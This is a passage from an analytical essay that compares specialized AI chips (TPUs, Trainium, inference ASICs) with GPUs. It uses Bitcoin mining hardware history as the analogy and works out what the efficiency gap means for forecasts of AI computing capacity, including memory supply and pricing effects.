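| 100 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

So a gain as large as Bitcoin's is conceivable only against a GPU that serves one user at a time, which is a very wasteful way to run one. If the GPU serves 100 users at once, the gain falls to about 3. These figures could be too high, because HBM uses less energy than the memory chips in this calculation, or too low, because a circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be simpler than a general multiplier. The table also leaves out storing and reading the users' conversations, which both kinds of chip have to do.

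The owner of a more specialized chip gives up flexibility. A transformer-only chip can load a new transformer but may be useless for the next architecture, and a chip with built-in weights cannot run an improved version of its model if the weights have changed. Groq had a milder form of this problem. It designed its original chip for convolutional networks, which were mainly used to recognize images, and later had to adapt it to transformers, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. Each chip had only 230 megabytes of memory, so even a medium-sized language model required many chips.

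### What happened in Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners combine a number with a summary of recent transactions and run the result through a function called SHA-256 twice. They compete to find a number that gives an output below a set threshold. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners try one number after another. Each try, called a hash, takes a few thousand simple operations. The usual measure of efficiency is joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy needed for a trillion tries.

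Michael Taylor, a computer engineer at the University of Washington, documented Bitcoin mining hardware in several papers. The table draws on his 2017 paper, *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, and, for the CPU and GPU, on *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, by Xie, Davidson and colleagues in his group. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

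| Hardware | Billion hashes per second | Watts | J/TH | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Intel i7-3930K CPUs | 0.13 | 310 | 2,385,000 | |
| AMD 7970 GPU (28 nm) | 0.68 | 285 | 419,000 | 5.7 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 0.86 | 39 | 45,000 | 9 |
| ASICMiner USB stick (130 nm) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7,600 | 6 |
| Antminer S9 (16 nm) | 13,500 | 1,323 | 98 | 77 |

Published histories of mining contain large errors. Miningboard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* overstates the USB stick's energy use per hash by a factor of 1,000. It gives 7,440,000 J/TH for a stick that computes 336 million hashes per second at 2.5 watts, which is 7.44 billionths of a joule per hash, or 7,440 J/TH. The site's claim that mining chips became 827,000 times more efficient in 13 years is therefore also 1,000 times too high, and the correct figure is about 827.

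Taylor's article has a smaller inconsistency. It describes the USB stick as 40 times as efficient as the GPU, and the best 16-nanometre miners as 100 times as efficient as the first ASICs, which multiply to 4,000. It nevertheless puts those miners 8,000 times ahead of GPUs. (The table implies 55 instead of 40 for the USB stick because Taylor's article assumes that the GPU draws about 200 watts.)

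The USB stick was more efficient than the GPU even though its manufacturing process was several generations older, so the 40- or 55-fold difference understates the gain from specialization. Xie and colleagues modeled a mining server with 28-nanometre ASICs, the same process as the GPU's, and estimated that it would use 510 J/TH, making it about 820 times as efficient as the GPU. According to Taylor, actual 28-nanometre miners used about 700 J/TH, which made them about 420 times as efficient as the GPU, using the lower estimate of the GPU's power.

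After the switch to ASICs, nearly all further progress came from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, used data on about 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to estimate how much a chip should improve just because its transistors are smaller, faster and more numerous. They then divided each mining chip's actual improvement by that estimate. Between the 130-nanometre and 16-nanometre generations, hashes per second per square millimetre rose 510-fold:

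510 ≈ 307 (better transistors) × 1.7 (better design)

Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the jump at the switch to ASICs a "non-recurring boost". There are only so many ways to lay out a fixed function in silicon, and designers found most of the good ones early. *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016) described one they had missed, a rearrangement of the mining calculation that cut costs by about 20%. According to D-Central's *Bitcoin ASIC Release Timeline*, the Antminer S23 had reached about 9.5 J/TH by 2025, making it ten times as efficient as the S9. GPUs also benefit from better transistors, so the 827-fold gain since 2013 is a poor guide to how much more efficient than GPUs ASICs can become.

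### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI

The GPU in the mining comparison had no circuit for SHA-256. Early comparisons of neural-network chips used a similar baseline and also found large gains. Xie and colleagues estimated that a 28-nanometre neural-network ASIC would do 199 times as much work per dollar of total cost as Nvidia's K20X, a GPU without tensor cores, compared with 1,057 times for mining. The K20X needed 865 watts per trillion operations per second, while the ASIC needed 7.7.

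GPUs have since passed that ASIC. Romeo Dean lists the H100 at a quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts of datacenter power, or 1 watt per trillion operations per second. The H100 is made on a newer process and this figure assumes peak speed, but at 30% of peak it would still use only 3.3 watts per trillion. This premise of the Bitcoin analogy fails today because Nvidia had a huge market for matrix multiplication and put a circuit for it into its GPUs.

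Mining also needs almost no memory traffic. A mining chip receives a small block of data, then tries billions of numbers without fetching anything else. The gain from specialized chips is smaller for Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, because its mining function needs a lot of SRAM. In Xie and colleagues' model, a 28-nanometre ASIC was about 155 times as efficient as the AMD 7970 at Litecoin mining, compared with 820 times at Bitcoin mining. Language models need far more memory than either, because they have to read billions of weights. An ASIC that stores those weights in HBM uses about as much energy to read them as a GPU does.

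Bitcoin mining's tolerance of errors carries over better to AI, but it gives ASICs little advantage over GPUs. A miner that gets a hash wrong loses only a small chance of a reward. *Bitcoin Mining*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, says that running a GPU 50% faster is worthwhile even if 30% of its results are wrong, since it still produces 5% more correct results (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). Neural networks tolerate rounding, which is why they can use FP8 and FP4, but GPUs support those formats too. Frequent random errors would be riskier in a language model, as each token it writes affects the ones that follow.

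Neural networks partly meet the remaining condition, a fixed algorithm. Bitcoin has always used SHA-256, while AI developers keep changing the size of their matrices, their number formats and the way they divide a model into parts. Their models still rely on matrix multiplication, which favors a programmable ASIC over a chip built for one model. These changes also give chip designers more ways to improve their chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that design improvements alone had made FPGAs up to six times better at running two image-recognition networks. In a post on the SIGARCH blog, they said that returns from specialization were still improving in deep learning but had stagnated in Bitcoin mining. However, GPU makers can adopt many of the same improvements.

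The best argument for the analogy is scale. Most leading language models have been transformers for years, and companies run them so often that inference can cost more than training over a model's lifetime, according to the blog post *The Rise of LLM ASICs* (2025). Taylor writes on his UC San Diego page that his early paper on mining chips predicted an "Age of Bespoke Silicon", and that every hyperscale datacenter company is now developing its own chips. Custom chips have indeed spread, but that is weak evidence of how efficient they are.

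Xie and colleagues offer a rule for when a custom chip is worth developing. It is likely to pay if a year of running the task on existing hardware costs at least twice as much as developing the chip, and the chip at least halves the running cost. The saving in a year would then cover the development cost. More generally, if a company spends S dollars a year on a task for T years, and a new chip does g times as much work per dollar, the chip saves:

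S × T × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year serving one model on GPUs and replaces the model after six months. A chip built for that model would save $250 million if it were twice as cost-effective as a GPU, $450 million if it were 10 times as cost-effective, and just under $500 million if it were 1,000 times as cost-effective. High volume can therefore justify a single-model chip that is only twice as cost-effective, if the chip costs less than $250 million to develop and is ready when the model is. If that chip arrives three months late, it saves only $125 million.

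## How much does the gap change forecasts of AI hardware?

AI forecasters' guesses about the gains from custom hardware have differed by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because they used different baselines. One forecaster expected gains of 10 to 1,000 times for narrow AI applications. As support, the forecaster estimated past gains of 100 to 400 times over ordinary CPU code by multiplying a GPU's lead over a CPU by an early TPU's lead over Google's previous hardware. Another would bet on a gain of less than 10 times over the hardware that other major AI companies use, but took for granted a gain of 1,000 times over a laptop's CPU. A third, who had helped model the future of GPUs, found a gain of 1,000 times plausible for the move from CPUs to GPUs but implausible for the move from GPUs to TPUs.

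AI companies already use GPUs and TPUs, so the relevant gap for forecasting AI hardware is the one between specialized chips and GPUs. In tests of TPUs and Trainium against GPUs of the same age, that gap has been at most a little over a factor of two.

### A one-time gain and a yearly trend

Switching to a more efficient kind of chip raises performance per dollar once, whereas forecasts rest mainly on how much chips improve every year. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a gain of m times equals this many years of ordinary progress:

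ln(m) / ln(1.49)

Total computing power grows faster than performance per dollar because companies also spend more. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The last column of the table uses that rate.

| One-time gain | Years of progress per dollar | Range from the 90% interval | Years of growth in new capacity |
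|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.0 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4–2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 5.8 | 4.5–7.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 11.5 | 9.1–15.0 | 5.0 |

If every new AI chip suddenly did twice as much work per dollar, a forecast of new computing capacity would therefore come true about nine months early. The second column also shows how long a chip would keep its lead if its maker stopped improving it. A chip twice as cost-effective as today's chips would be average after 1.7 years.

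The trend is less smooth than it appears in the table. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A 1.5-fold gain equals seven years of progress at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one.

Companies would probably adopt specialized chips gradually. If the switch doubled performance per dollar over five years, on top of existing growth of 49% a year, growth would rise to 71% a year (1.49 × 2^(1/5) = 1.71), but only for those five years. After ten years, a dollar would buy 108 times as much performance as at the start, compared with 54 times without the new chips. A forecaster who extended the 71% growth over the whole decade would predict 216 times, twice the correct figure.

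### Only part of the spending moves

If a share s of spending moves to chips that do m times as much work per dollar, average performance per dollar rises by this factor:

1 + s(m − 1)

Moving 20% of spending from GPUs to chips that are 1.5 times as cost-effective raises average cost-effectiveness by 10%. Moving the same 20% to chips that are 10 times as cost-effective would raise it by 180%, so a gap that large would change hardware forecasts a lot.

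Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 provide a check on the formula. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e took up about 5% of spending on AI chips and supplied about 11% of the performance. They delivered 2.4 times as much performance per dollar as the average of the other chips, which raised the overall average by 7%, or about two months of progress at the trend rate. Even this overstates their advantage, because only Nvidia's prices include the chip designer's margin.

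The share of specialized chips has grown since then. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing power.

Chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 come to about 5.4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data. If quarterly sales grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would have reached about 10.7 million by the third quarter of 2026, and Broadcom's TPUs would make up about a fifth of that total. This share is approximate because the two datasets measure performance slightly differently. Trainium2 supplied about 4% of the performance sold in late 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its Trainium estimates as the least certain in the database.

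Companies that own or rent TPUs plan to use many more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October OpenAI said it would buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. If specialized chips are 1.5 times as cost-effective as GPUs and their share of spending rises from 20% to 50%, average cost-effectiveness rises from 1.10 to 1.25 times that of an all-GPU market. That increase equals about four months of the trend.

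Multiplying the 49% trend by an ASIC's full advantage counts some gains twice, because the trend already covers everything companies bought, including TPUs, Trainium and GPUs with tensor cores. Specialization adds to the trend only if companies shift further toward specialized chips or the gap widens. Epoch AI's measure removes the speed gain from smaller number formats, so a forecaster can add that gain separately unless the ASIC's published advantage already includes it.

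How computing capacity is measured can matter as much as which chip is used. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. These figures differ by a factor of 1.8, about as much as the best measured advantage of a TPU.

### If GPUs stop improving

A one-time gain is worth more years of progress when progress is slow. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPUs would stop improving sometime between 2027 and 2035. The model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, in which smaller transistors and more cores explain almost all of the progress. Epoch's researchers assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of them. The median dates for reaching these two limits were 2030 and 2033.

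At the forecast plateau, a top GPU would do between 10^14 and 10^15 32-bit operations per second, not counting its tensor cores. With tensor cores, an H100 already does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. The forecast could still be right, because it was about a different kind of arithmetic, but a GPU's AI performance can be much higher than the quantity the model predicts. The model also leaves out three-dimensional chip designs and other kinds of hardware.

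Epoch AI's forecast of 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar is too high because it doesn't divide by the price of the GPU. That range is the total number of operations one GPU at the plateau would do in an assumed lifetime of three years. At $10,000 per GPU, the forecast would be 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar.

Another doubling of efficiency from specialization seems possible after the plateau, but a hundredfold gain would need a much more specialized chip and a workload that suits it. Dally estimates that removing the instruction overhead that remains in Nvidia's GPUs would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 1.12, and Google's TPU v4 did 2.2 times as much work per joule as the A100.

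Slower GPU progress would make such narrow chips a better investment, though. If GPUs improved by 10% a year, a chip with a twofold lead would stay ahead for 7.3 years instead of 1.7, leaving more time to recover its design cost.

Some forecasts already include specialization. According to Epoch AI, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra listed specialized hardware as one of several causes of a fall in the price of computation, which would level off after dropping by about six orders of magnitude. A twofold gain is only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, while a gain of 400 to 800 times, like Bitcoin's, would be nearly three.

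### The chips in AI 2027

Romeo Dean's April 2025 hardware forecast for the AI 2027 scenario gives specialized chips a small role in the world's supply but a large one inside the leading AI company. To forecast the world's supply, he multiplied growth in chip efficiency (arithmetic per unit of chip area), at 1.35 times a year, by growth in the area of AI chips produced, at 1.65 times a year. Without specialization, he expected the average chip made in 2027 to be 2.2 times as efficient as an H100. He raised this to 2.4 times, only 9% higher, because he expected AI systems to help design chips, with most of the gain coming from new inference chips.

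Yet the forecast's imagined inference chip looks far better than the GPU Dean expected Nvidia to sell in the same year:

| | Imagined 2027 chip | Nvidia R200 Ultra, as projected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ownership | $600,000 | $100,000 | 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 720 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 37.5 |
| Stacks of HBM | 360 | 12 | 30 |
| Bandwidth per $1,000 | 1.2 TB/s | 0.19 TB/s | 6.25 |
| Bandwidth per stack | 2.0 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 1.25 |

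The lead in bandwidth per dollar splits into two factors:

6.25 = 1.25 (bandwidth per stack) × 5 (stacks per dollar)

Most of the lead therefore comes from cheaper stacks, and Nvidia's profit margin could explain most of the difference in price. Dean prices the imagined chip at close to its manufacturing cost because its owner designs it, whereas a buyer of the R200 Ultra also pays Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia's fourfold markup applied to the GPU's whole $100,000, removing it would cut the lead from 6.25 to about 1.6. This probably overcorrects, because the cost of ownership includes server parts that Nvidia doesn't sell.

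The forecast's numbers also make it hard to see how such chips could raise average efficiency. The imagined chip does as much arithmetic as 100 H100s with the silicon of 60, so it is 1.67 times as efficient as an H100 by Dean's measure. This is below the 2.2 he expected without specialization, so chips like it would lower the average unless other specialized chips made up for them. They would also be rare. In the forecast, the leading company uses about 10,000 of them to automate its research in late 2027, equal to a million of the world's 100 million H100-equivalents.

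Some of the forecast can already be checked:

- Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 15 million in early January 2026.
- He expected the cost of an H100-equivalent to halve between 2023 and 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on chips in 2025 bought about 2.35 times as much performance as in 2023 (1.23 × 1.91), although this counts only the price of the chips and Dean also counted servers and networking.
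- He expected leading AI companies to produce more of their own chips in 2027. Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip by the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

No chip like the imagined one has appeared yet. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Ironwood's memory bandwidth at 7.37 TB/s, while Nvidia's B200 has 8 TB/s. The inference tests imply hourly costs of $1.21 for Ironwood and $1.73 for the B200, which gives Ironwood about 1.3 times as much bandwidth per dollar. At Google's own lower cost, the ratio is 1.55.

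### Memory, packaging and power

Buyers can afford more chips if each one is cheaper, but chipmakers may not be able to produce more. Dean expected HBM and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, to limit production through 2027. He did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers, since AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. More recently, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also treated HBM as the bottleneck and calculated how many AI chips companies could make from projected HBM shipments.

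TPUs and Trainium don't avoid this shortage, because they use the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's GPUs. An Ironwood chip and a B200 each carry 192 gigabytes of HBM, so a fixed supply of memory limits both to the same number of chips. Ironwood equals about 2.3 H100s in peak speed and the B200 about 2.5, so making Ironwoods instead of B200s would lower the world's peak computing power by about 8%, however much money it saved. The imagined AI 2027 chip has six times the GPU's bandwidth per dollar, but with a fixed number of HBM stacks it would raise total bandwidth by only 25%. If the limit were the number of memory layers, the increase would be 67%, because the chip's stacks have 12 layers and the GPU's have 16.

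When electricity is the limit, a chip that does more work per joule lets a data center do more computing. According to Epoch AI, a data center draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. If a new chip does twice as much work per joule and the other equipment's power use per unit of work also halves, the site's output doubles. If the other equipment's power use per unit of work stays the same, output rises by only a third. More efficient chips and equipment don't speed up the construction of power plants or grid connections.

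Demand may also outgrow a one-time gain quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, although it called the demand figures highly uncertain. At those rates, the faster growth in demand would cancel out a one-time doubling of supply in less than eight months.

### When the gap closes through prices

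If the gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin, Nvidia could close it by cutting prices, without improving its hardware. If it cut all its prices by 30%, about as much as Patel and colleagues think OpenAI saved, each dollar would buy 1.43 times as many GPUs. An ASIC that had been 1.5 times as cost-effective as a GPU would then be only 1.05 times as cost-effective.

Competition from ASICs can make AI hardware more cost-effective even as it narrows the gap between ASICs and GPUs, so a forecaster who looks only at the gap could underestimate its effect. Suppose 20% of spending goes to chips that are 1.5 times as cost-effective as GPUs at their old price. Average performance per dollar then rises by 10%. If Nvidia also cuts its prices by 30% to keep the other 80% of spending, the average rises by 44% instead, and most of the gain goes to companies that never bought an ASIC.

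Those figures depend on Nvidia being able to supply the extra GPUs. If a shortage of HBM limits how many chips can be made, a price cut saves Nvidia's customers money but adds no computing power. Forecasts should therefore include the price cut if they are based on budgets, but not if they are based on memory supply.
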